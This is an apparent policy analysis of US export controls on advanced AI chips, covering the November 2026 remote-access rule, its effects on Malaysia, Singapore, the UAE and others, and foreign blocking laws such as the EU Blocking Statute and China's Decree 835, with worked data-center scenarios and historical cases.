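Singapore had prepared for a different American system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Its official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get advanced chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. The roughly 150 countries in between, including Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE, each had a basic cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Companies could exceed the cap if they passed a security review, and Singapore's trade ministry promised to support local companies that applied.

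Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, while BIS staff, on instruction, enforced the older license requirements (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026).

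The November 2026 rule on remote access formally repealed the tiers and took effect on November 19. In its announcement, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Two of the rule's requirements matter to host states, one about where chips go and the other about whom they serve.

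The destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on to forbidden users. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any of them, regardless of who the data center's customers are. National Law Review (2026) lists the factors BIS will consider case by case, including how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A host government's cooperation can therefore affect whether its companies get chips. Singapore will presumably point to its inspections, and BIS could reply that Singapore has no license requirement of its own for these chips.

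Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products and quantities. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market, in which local operators wait for licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. The exemption makes some sense because BIS can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it also helps American cloud companies take business even from Singaporean competitors that have never had a Chinese customer.

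An exporter needs a license to supply a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives companies with headquarters or parents in China and other listed countries more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the equivalent of about 750 H100s. This applies in every foreign country, including to data centers that American companies own. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies buy more than twice that amount without a license as a small order. But that limit counted all of a buyer's purchases, while the new one counts only the computing power that serves companies from China and the other listed countries.

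BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centers that share work, so splitting a customer between two connected sites doesn't lower the total. The license requirement can also apply to indirect service, such as when a data center rents chips to a Japanese company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese one. Before shipping, exporters have to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns those customers. Holland & Knight reads the rule to mean that an exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data center won't provide enough information. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls such a refusal a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. A careful supplier would stop the shipment under either reading.

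Data centers that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to these companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H100s in a data center in Johor and has rented 500 of them to a Chinese AI company since 2025. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the Chinese company is using about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

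The operator can keep serving this tenant without a license. It still must track the total computing power of its Chinese customers at the site, because BIS appears to count them together, and a new one renting 300 chips would put the total over the limit. Under a May 2025 BIS policy, which Covington summarizes, the operator may also need a license at any scale if it has reason to know that a model trained on the chips will serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

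The operator's other problem is that, because it is Malaysian, it needs a license for new chips even if it evicts the tenant. It may evict the tenant anyway, believing that an application with no Chinese customers will be approved more easily. That would be overcompliance, and I expect it to be common.

A smaller operator could be worse off. If the company had only 800 H100s and rented 500 to the same tenant, its total would still be under 12 million TPP, but the tenant would be using 62.5 percent of the computing power. Under BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, the original shipments would therefore have been violations.

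Now suppose the tenant of the larger operator asks for 1,000 chips, or about 15.8 million TPP. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Malaysia that needs authorization, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The 90-day period does not help, since it covers only services that existed before the rule. The operator can:

- limit the tenant to 758 chips, which comes to just under 12 million TPP if it has no other Chinese customers;
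- apply for a license, which BIS will consider case by case, and keep the tenant at its present level in the meantime;
- provide the computing power only for ranking and recommending products or posts, with the necessary report to BIS; or
- let the tenant go elsewhere.

If the tenant had already been using 1,000 chips before the rule, the operator would have the same choices but could continue the service until February 17. After that, A&O Shearman says, it would face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the operator would break by continuing, a gap connected to the unsettled question of whether renting out a chip is an export. An operator that never needed another American chip or repair could try to exploit this gap, but few data centers are in that position.

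### Malaysia's permit and its pledge to comply

Malaysia has put one part of the American controls into its own law. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, re-export or transship American high-performance AI chips, or to move them in transit through the country. It announced this days after Bloomberg reported that US officials were drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, not their use inside the country, so an operator in Johor would not have violated the rule by renting 10,000 chips to a Chinese company.

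After the November rule, Malaysia was publicly more accommodating than Singapore. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. Officials also prepared advice that operators should not host, lease space to or provide services to Megaspeed and the other newly listed companies. This advice goes beyond the Entity List, which restricts sending American items to a listed company but does not generally forbid leasing it space.

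Malaysia has clear economic reasons for not adopting the controls. CNA puts data center investment in the country at nearly $100 billion since 2021. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions could cut growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 if they disrupted data centers for six months and delayed a quarter of the capacity under construction. That loss would be modest for an economy growing at over 5 percent, but a few companies and the state of Johor would probably bear much of it.

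Malaysia may struggle to carry out its pledge. In late November the trade ministry did not know which operators had customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose this, and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A planned data center law would make them report imports of chips that fall under US controls, but the bill is not due in parliament until 2027. Johari also said "We cannot simply accuse" and refused to accept accusations about re-exports without shipping documents.

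Colocation, in which a data center provides space, power and cooling and the tenant brings its own servers, adds another difficulty. YTL Power's Johor site hosted chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary reportedly ran for Alibaba. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that YTL says the new rule does not affect its colocation business. YTL also called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It may be right about its own legal duties, because the rule applies to whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. But its tenants still need licenses, and a landlord loses rent if they can't get them.

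### Access for named parties in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE negotiated its terms in advance. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a partnership that included a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable group of countries. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's commitment to implement export controls that protect American technology as one reason for the change.

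For AI chips, however, BIS gave the favorable treatment only to parties it names. UAE government agencies, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive the chips without a license, as can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE needs a license, though the November rule gives their applications a presumption of approval. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Others can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. Even approved parties still need licenses where the rules on Chinese customers require them.

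The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless the two "become US companies" by then. BIS has not defined the phrase, which could mean anything from setting up an American parent to selling control to Americans. A sale of control would be surprising because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 has already begun removing Chinese equipment to gain American access, starting in 2023, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the next year. Morgan Lewis says that some UAE companies have developed systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

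The UAE has received more than Singapore but has given up more. BIS decides which Emirati companies qualify and can in effect set conditions on who owns them. Singapore lets American officials inspect companies but has not agreed to anything comparable. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE arrangement to be the template for other Gulf and strategic partners. I doubt Singapore would accept it in that form, because letting Washington choose the companies would be hard to reconcile with its practice of telling China and the United States the same thing.

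American officials are sending Singapore mixed messages about the value of its approach. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised its cooperation and said that trustworthy entities would keep their access, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. But BIS had put Singapore under the new license requirement two weeks earlier. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, sees the rule as a sign of specific displeasure. The first decisions on license applications from Singaporean companies will be better evidence of the American view than either statement.

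### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Much less is on the public record about the other three countries on BIS's list, and most of it concerns companies. BIS listed a Megaspeed subsidiary in Thailand. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysian officials said it was not a Malaysian company, and The Business Times describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use remotely. This seemed legal at the time. Even if each chip scored no higher than an H100, the arrangement would reach three times the new threshold, so Indosat would now need a license to continue it.

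Brazil is the only country on the list outside Southeast Asia. In December 2025 TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in Beijing, announced a large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará. The exemption for recommender systems might cover much of the data center's work, since TikTok mainly uses AI to choose which videos to show. But the definition of a recommender system excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so the same chips could not also run a video generator.

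### Whether a host state may use Huawei's chips

A host state that dislikes these terms could turn to Chinese chips. On May 13, 2025, the day the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D. After Chinese protests, BIS soon changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using such chips, but it did not change the legal argument in the guidance.

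BIS reasons that Huawei's chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule makes them subject to US jurisdiction. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, the company that made the chips for Huawei needed a US license. BIS believes the chipmaker probably had none, which would make their production a violation. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. Publishing the guidance made it harder for buyers to claim ignorance. BIS made an exception for people who obtain the chips only to test them.

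Host states have good reason to question this control. When Malaysia follows American rules on Nvidia chips, it accepts a condition that came with an American product. But a Malaysian company can run Ascend chips for Malaysian customers without any American involvement, and Huawei is willing to sell them. The American claim depends on a presumed violation in a Chinese factory, which a user in Kuala Lumpur can't verify. Singapore's position that it has no duty to enforce unilateral controls already covers this one. Amir Hamzah's promise to follow the rules of the relevant country is less clear, because Malaysians might say that the relevant country for a Huawei chip is China.

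Malaysia nearly tested the guidance within a week. On May 19, 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. The government avoided challenging the American position but never said it accepted it.

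A private operator faces a similar risk. Suppose the Johor company offers its Chinese tenant Ascend chips instead of more H100s. No American supplier has to approve the sale, but on BIS's theory the chips are controlled items, and they might count toward the 12 million TPP. The operator also needs BIS licenses to expand its Nvidia capacity, and using Ascend chips would not help those applications. A company that has no American chips and wants none has much less to fear, unless it uses American banks or software. The guidance therefore mainly deters companies that depend on American technology. China has since threatened penalties against companies that help enforce it.

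## Laws that forbid companies to comply

In 2025, China threatened to block a foreign control when it warned companies against helping to enforce the American guidance on Huawei's chips. A blocking law forbids people and companies to obey foreign controls or sanctions that the government names in a list or an order. Anyone who loses money because a company obeyed can usually sue that company. Most blocking laws also let companies ask for permission to obey, in full or in part, if disobeying the foreign state would seriously harm them.

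A company can normally decide how much of a foreign control to accept, but under a blocking law its own government decides. Governments have used these laws more successfully to press foreign states to back down than to protect companies, which still face the foreign state's penalties.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law in response to the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union, and on December 30 he tightened controls on American oil and gas equipment, hoping to delay a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. On June 18, 1982, he extended the controls to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies using American technology under license (Appleton, *Dresser Industries*, 1984).

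The licensees mattered because several European companies were supplying the pipeline with turbines whose rotors General Electric had designed. The US government could argue that these companies were bound by contract. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), foreign buyers of American technology had since the early 1950s signed a clause agreeing to follow US rules when selling the technology, or products made with it, to third countries. But European companies had signed Soviet contracts before the June order, so obeying it meant breaking agreements that were lawful when they made them.

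The European Community (1982) called on Washington to withdraw the sanctions, but its members differed in how far they went to oppose them. France requisitioned the compressors that the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, was making, and ordered the subsidiary to ship them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982), two leading French opposition groups said this might be illegal. Italy promised that companies would honor their contracts but had not ordered them to when the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* appeared.

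Britain already had a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. On June 30 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order under it that named the American re-export rules. On August 2 he forbade four companies, all of which had signed their contracts before the embargo, to comply with those rules. Seven companies had received such directions by the end of the dispute, according to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament. Cockfield told the House of Lords that many jobs were at risk, about 3,000 by another peer's count, and that it was unfair for the United States to keep selling grain to the Soviet Union while its allies bore the cost of the embargo (Hansard 1982). He said he had limited the directions to avoid escalating the dispute, so Britain blocked only part of the American rule.

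The US Commerce Department responded with temporary denial orders, which cut a company off from American goods and technology. Dresser's French subsidiary shipped three compressors to Riga on August 26, and Commerce asked for an order against it two hours after the ship sailed. The other companies that shipped received the same treatment:

| Company | Country | Shipment | US order (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
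| Dresser (France) | France | 3 compressors | August 26 |
| Creusot-Loire | France | the same 3 compressors | August 26 |
| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | 2 turbines | September 4 |
| John Brown | Britain | 6 turbines | September 9 |
| AEG-Kanis | West Germany | 2 turbines | October 5 |
| Mannesmann | West Germany | the same 2 turbines | October 5 |

The orders against the French companies at first covered everything from the United States. Twelve days later, Commerce narrowed the one against Dresser to oil and gas equipment and technology. Secretary of State George Shultz and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige urged Reagan to limit any penalty on John Brown in the same way. A New York Times report archived in Papers Past quotes an official as saying, "The full denial order could destroy the firm ..." The Reagan administration was complying only in part with its own policy, because full enforcement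 would have hurt companies it did not want to destroy.

Dresser asked an American court to block the denial orders, arguing that France had compelled the shipment and that its employees there would have faced civil and criminal penalties if they had refused. American law sometimes excuses conduct that a foreign government compels. The administration replied that Dresser had not tried to get out of the French order and had encouraged France to issue it. The court denied Dresser's requests for emergency relief. A company that hopes to use a blocking order as a defense in the United States should therefore avoid asking for one and be able to show that it tried to get an exemption.

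A Dutch court ordered a company to act against a foreign export control without relying on a blocking law. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors used to search for oil and gas. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the delivery terms named the Soviet Union, and Sensor later refused to deliver because of the American embargo of June 1982. On September 17, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court at The Hague considered when international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad. It held that Sensor was a Dutch company, so Washington could not treat it as American, and that a Dutch shipment to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. It ordered Sensor to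 deliver. Where a court takes this view, a foreign control does not excuse a breach of contract, and a company may be unable to comply with the control even if its own government has not intervened.

Reagan abandoned the controls on November 13. Commerce removed the December and June controls and let companies, including American ones, export equipment for transporting oil and gas under a general license. Reagan announced that the allies had agreed to strengthen CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo on communist states, to align their export credits, and to sign no new Soviet gas contracts during a joint study. France said the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement.

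The blocking orders contributed to this result, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The companies already had much of the technology they needed. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have serious difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on its own resources, and thought the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would most likely make the 40 missing rotors under an existing contract. The United States was also punishing companies from four of its main allies at once. A company that depended on new American supplies every month would have been in a much weaker position.

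### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, after Congress passed laws that penalized foreign companies for certain dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Article 5 forbids EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU to comply with the American laws listed in the statute's annex, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". It therefore binds the European subsidiary of an American company, but not a branch. Companies must tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests. They can sue anyone who causes them losses by applying a listed law, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on one. Each member state sets its own penalties.

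The ban covers only the foreign rules listed in the annex, however far other rules reach. After President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Commission expanded the annex to include several laws behind the renewed American sanctions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object. The change took effect on August 7, the day the first of those sanctions returned.

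A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply "fully or partially" with the foreign law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. Clearstream, a German securities depository, had withheld dividends from IFIC, an Iranian-owned company in Germany. In 2020 the Commission allowed Clearstream to follow certain American laws for 12 months when handling IFIC's securities, and it later renewed the permission. IFIC complained that the Commission had not heard its side, but the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2023. The procedure protects the company that applies but harms the customer whom the statute is supposed to help.

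The statute has sometimes led the United States to give way. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG, which an American investment firm was buying, closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers to comply with US sanctions. Austria opened proceedings under the statute. The United States then gave the bank a license to keep the accounts, the bank restored them, and Austria dropped the case. The US government lost little by making this exception for so few retail customers.

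### Bank Melli and the companies that left Iran

Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, bought its telephone and internet service from Telekom Deutschland. The sanctions on the bank returned on November 5, 2018, and eleven days later Telekom Deutschland ended all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the statute.

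The Court of Justice answered in December 2021. It held that:

- the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything, so a company that obeys out of caution can break it;
- a company may end a contract without giving reasons, if national law allows this, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason;
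- a national court can annul the termination, unless this would have disproportionate effects on the company, such as heavy losses in the United States;
- in weighing those effects, the national court can take into account that the company never asked the Commission for permission.

The shift in the burden of proof is the most useful part of the decision for a sanctioned customer, who rarely has access to the company's internal emails. But the exception for disproportionate effects is likely to matter most to the companies with the largest American business, which are also the most likely to obey American sanctions. The decision therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to apply for permission than to keep the customer.

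Most large European companies left Iran anyway. Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of the South Pars gas field. It said in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, and it withdrew that August after failing to get a US waiver. Siemens, Maersk, Daimler and the carmaker PSA also stopped or cut back their Iranian business. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

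The trade figures can't show what would have happened without the statute, which may have kept some smaller companies with no American business from leaving Iran. But companies had much more to fear from American penalties than from European ones. Germany caps the fine for breaking the statute at €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion for violating American sanctions. Member states could raise their fines, but fines large enough to outweigh American penalties would leave some companies facing ruin whichever law they broke. The Commission would probably have to let those companies comply with the sanctions.

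### Using the statute against the MATCH Act

The annex to the EU's blocking statute lists no American controls on chips or chipmaking machines, so ASML can lawfully comply with such controls today. The Commission would have to add the MATCH Act to the annex before the statute could forbid ASML to comply with it. CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026), which follows a Reuters report, cites a trade policy expert who suggested using the statute if the Netherlands, the Commission, Germany and France fail to stop the bill.

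The Commission probably has time to amend the statute. The 2018 amendment took two months, and the MATCH Act would give allies at least 150 days before American controls applied. But if the statute forced ASML to keep servicing Chinese factories and the US government responded with a denial order like the one against Dresser, ASML could lose parts that it needs for every customer, including the lasers that Cymer makes in San Diego. ASML would therefore have a strong case for permission to comply with the American controls, and the Commission would find it hard to refuse. The Dutch government could also still refuse licenses under its own law, which the statute does not affect.

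Listing the act would still show Congress that the EU was prepared to make enforcement costly. The alternative is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation aimed at the foreign government instead of the EU's own companies. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to push the EU or a member state into adopting, changing or dropping a policy. The MATCH Act closely fits this description because its stated purpose is to get allies to adopt American controls. After finding coercion and attempting to negotiate, the EU can respond with tariffs or restrict American companies' access to services markets, public contracts or investment.

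The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would let ASML comply while the EU put pressure on Washington, which seems better for ASML than a law forbidding it to comply. But the process is slow. The Commission has about four months to examine a case, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority, so these steps alone could take more than 150 days. Member states with less interest in ASML would also have to accept the risk of American retaliation.

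### China's 2021 rules and Decree 835

China has two blocking regimes, and it used both for the first time in May 2026. The Ministry of Commerce issued the older one in January 2021, drawing partly on the EU's statute. It covers foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with third countries, such as an American sanction on a Chinese refiner for buying Iranian oil. Under the procedure described in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*, a Chinese party affected by such a measure should report it to the ministry within 30 days. If officials from several departments find the measure unjustified, the ministry can issue an order forbidding anyone to recognize, enforce or observe it. Chinese parties can apply for an exemption, and the ministry should normally decide within 30 days. Those who suffer losses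 can sue in Chinese courts.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the newer regime in April 2026 as Decree 835. It can reach any foreign measure that China regards as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, including sanctions, export controls and demands for evidence, whether or not a third country is involved. It works in stages:

1. **Identification.** The Ministry of Justice considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. It may then publish its finding, after which no organization or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.
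2. **Permission.** A Chinese person or company that has to comply because of special circumstances can apply for approval to do so within a defined scope.
3. **Damages.** A Chinese party that suffers losses because someone carried out the measure can sue for compensation and for an order to stop.
4. **Prohibition orders.** The Ministry of Justice can order a particular company to stop carrying out the measure. A company that disobeys faces fines and limits on trade, public contracts, travel and data transfers.
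5. **The Malicious Entity List.** China can list foreign organizations and people who promote or take part in the measure, freeze their assets in China, bar them from the country and ban dealings with them. It can extend these penalties to organizations they control.

The gap between the first stage and the fourth leaves some room for partial compliance. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by two Chinese lawyers, argues that a company that obeys an announced measure without permission risks a lawsuit, but faces no administrative penalty unless it defies a prohibition order. It also says that the Malicious Entity List is generally for politicians, think tanks and advisers rather than commercial companies. Nothing in the regulations exempts companies, though officials may well intend to use the list as the paper describes. White & Case's *China issues new countering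 improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that listing could expose a whole corporate group.

China first used Decree 835 on May 15, when the Ministry of Justice rejected an EU foreign-subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. The case concerned demands for information inside China, not an export control.

### The order on five refiners

The Ministry of Commerce issued its first order under the 2021 rules on May 2, 2026. On April 24 the United States had sanctioned the Dalian refinery of Hengli Petrochemical, one of China's largest private refiners, for allegedly buying Iranian oil. Hengli denied trading with Iran. The order covers American sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refiners, but not those on ships and ports under the same programs.

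According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese companies, foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China. Stephenson Harwood's *China’s first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) describes a broader scope, which might include a Singaporean bank that refuses to honor Hengli's letter of credit. The difference may matter little, because both law firms expect that injured Chinese parties can sue foreign companies, and a court can collect from those companies' assets in China.

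Stephenson Harwood also thinks the order doesn't affect American primary sanctions, which cover Americans and transactions linked to the United States, including most dollar payments. On this reading, a Singaporean bank could refuse Hengli's dollar payments without breaching the order, but not its yuan payments. Handling the yuan payments would still expose the bank to secondary sanctions, which don't require an American link, so dividing business by currency reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

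China's own authorities have made similar distinctions. Before the order came out, the financial regulator verbally told the country's largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refiners but not to call in existing ones, according to The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The instruction may have reflected ordinary caution about troubled borrowers, but it had much the same effect as partial compliance with the American sanctions.

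Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing had long denounced unilateral sanctions while quietly letting its largest companies comply with them. State banks kept their access to the dollar, and the government sent business with Iran through the smaller Bank of Kunlun, which the United States eventually sanctioned. The May order made that policy harder to defend in public but may not have ended it.

### Whether China has blocked a control on AI chips

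As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have issued a blocking order against any American control on AI chips. The closest it came was a warning in May 2025, which created no new obligation. The Ministry of Commerce said that anyone who implemented or helped to implement the American guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors could be violating Chinese law, as Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reported.

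China objected strongly to the November 2026 rule on remote access but did not block it. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Foreign Ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for what Decree 835 is meant to counter. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Beijing had a reason to wait, as President Xi was about to host President Trump. Their trade truce was also due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

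If China did block the American rule, it would probably use the 2021 rules. The American rule restricts business between Chinese companies and data centers in third countries such as Malaysia, and Article 19 of Decree 835 sends cases about trade with third countries to other provisions. Decree 835 would be the more natural basis for blocking an American refusal to let Nvidia ship directly to Shanghai, which involves no third country. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities” Complying with* includes a full translation of the decree.

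China also has less to gain from a blocking order on chips than from one on oil. Chinese banks can keep lending to Hengli in yuan, but China cannot force Nvidia to ship chips. A foreign data center that faced Chinese lawsuits for cutting off a customer might stop taking Chinese customers altogether, which would leave Chinese AI companies with less computing power.

Beijing has so far avoided punishing ordinary companies for obeying American rules. In August 2026 it sanctioned several US organizations for supporting American measures over forced labor in Xinjiang. Mondaq's *Auditing The Auditors* points out that Beijing targeted organizations that provide the evidence, such as auditors and a firm that maps supply chains, and did not sanction the companies that drop Chinese suppliers. When the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba that November, the Ministry of Commerce only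 reserved the right to act, even though the case closely resembled the refiners' case.

### A data center operator under both laws

Suppose the Malaysian operator with 2,000 H100s in Johor also has a subsidiary in Shanghai that finds customers. A Chinese AI company has rented 1,000 of the chips since 2025 under a contract that runs through 2027. After February 17, 2027, the American rule would let the operator provide only 758 of them without a license, so the conflict concerns the remaining 242.

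If China has not issued a blocking order, the operator can cut the customer to 758 chips without breaking a blocking law. The customer could still sue for breach of contract, or under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese parties sue those who implement discriminatory foreign measures. The Shanghai subsidiary may also have to report the restriction to the Ministry of Commerce within 30 days.

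Now suppose the ministry blocks the November rule. The subsidiary, as a Chinese company, could no longer help to withdraw the 242 chips because of the American rule. The operator could still:

- keep the 758 chips running, which both laws allow;
- apply to BIS for a license covering the other 242;
- have the subsidiary apply to the Chinese ministry for an exemption covering the same 242; and
- agree with the customer to use the chips only for ranking products or posts, which the American rule exempts if the operator files a report.

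The operator should apply to both governments for permission, because permission from either one would end the conflict. Applying is useful even if both refuse. Washington faulted Dresser for not seeking relief from the French order, and a Chinese court may be more sympathetic to a company that tried to get an American license. Stephenson Harwood describes a 2024 case in which a Chinese company sued a European one that had suspended payment because of US sanctions. The case ended when the European company got an American license and paid.

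If both governments refuse, the operator will probably obey the American one. A customer that pays $2 an hour for each chip and has to pay $3 elsewhere would lose about $2.1 million a year on 242 chips, and the operator may also have to pay a Chinese fine. But losing access to new American chips and repairs would put the whole site at risk. The operator could try to end the contract on commercial grounds, but a blocking order would allow this only if the grounds were real, and a court may doubt grounds that the operator first raises a week before an American deadline.

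ASML would face the same conflict with more at stake. If the MATCH Act passed and the United States refused to license servicing, ASML would have to stop maintaining the restricted machines. China could order ASML's Chinese subsidiary to continue, and the engineers there would have to obey, but the spare parts would stay in the Netherlands.

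## Sanctions that leave room for partial participation

A blocking law puts two governments in conflict, with companies caught between them. Sanctions cause less of this conflict when the issuing state decides in advance how much business with the target it will accept from others. The United States did this for buyers of Iranian oil, and the G7 countries did it for buyers of Russian oil. Turkey has imposed no sanctions of its own on Russia, but it has limited some of the trade that Western governments object to. These arrangements differ mainly in whether the issuing state measures barrels, prices or payments.

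### Iran: exceptions for buyers that cut back

On December 31, 2011, President Obama signed a law aimed at foreign banks that handled payments for Iran's oil. A bank that carried out a "significant financial transaction" with Iran's central bank could lose its accounts in the United States. But the law made an exception for the banks of any country that had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude. US officials reviewed each country every 180 days, and a country had to cut again to keep its exception. Under the text OFAC publishes, a country that had received an exception and then cut its purchases to zero could also keep it.

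Congress did not say how much a country had to cut its purchases of Iranian oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020), the Obama administration adopted 18 percent, a figure that senators had proposed in a letter. The administration measured the cut by the total a country paid, so a buyer could presumably get some credit for negotiating a lower price. This fitted the aim of reducing Iran's income.

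Three successive cuts of 18 percent would reduce a country's purchases from 320,000 barrels a day to about 176,000. India came close, going from 320,000 in 2011 to an average of 190,000 in 2014–2016. China went from 550,000 to 410,000, whereas three such cuts would have left it at about 303,000. Part of the gap arose because an interim nuclear deal let buyers stop cutting, and EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) records that Chinese purchases grew again in 2014. Still, the United States seems to have accepted smaller cuts from China, its largest and least dependent counterpart.

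| Buyer (barrels a day) | 2011 | 2014–2016 | May 2018 | October 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 550,000 | 410,000 | 700,000 | 838,000 | 167,000 |
| India | 320,000 | 190,000 | 620,000 | 354,000 | 0 |
| Turkey | 200,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 161,000 | 0 |
| All buyers | 2.5 million | 1.06 million | 2.45 million | 1.6 million | 234,000 |

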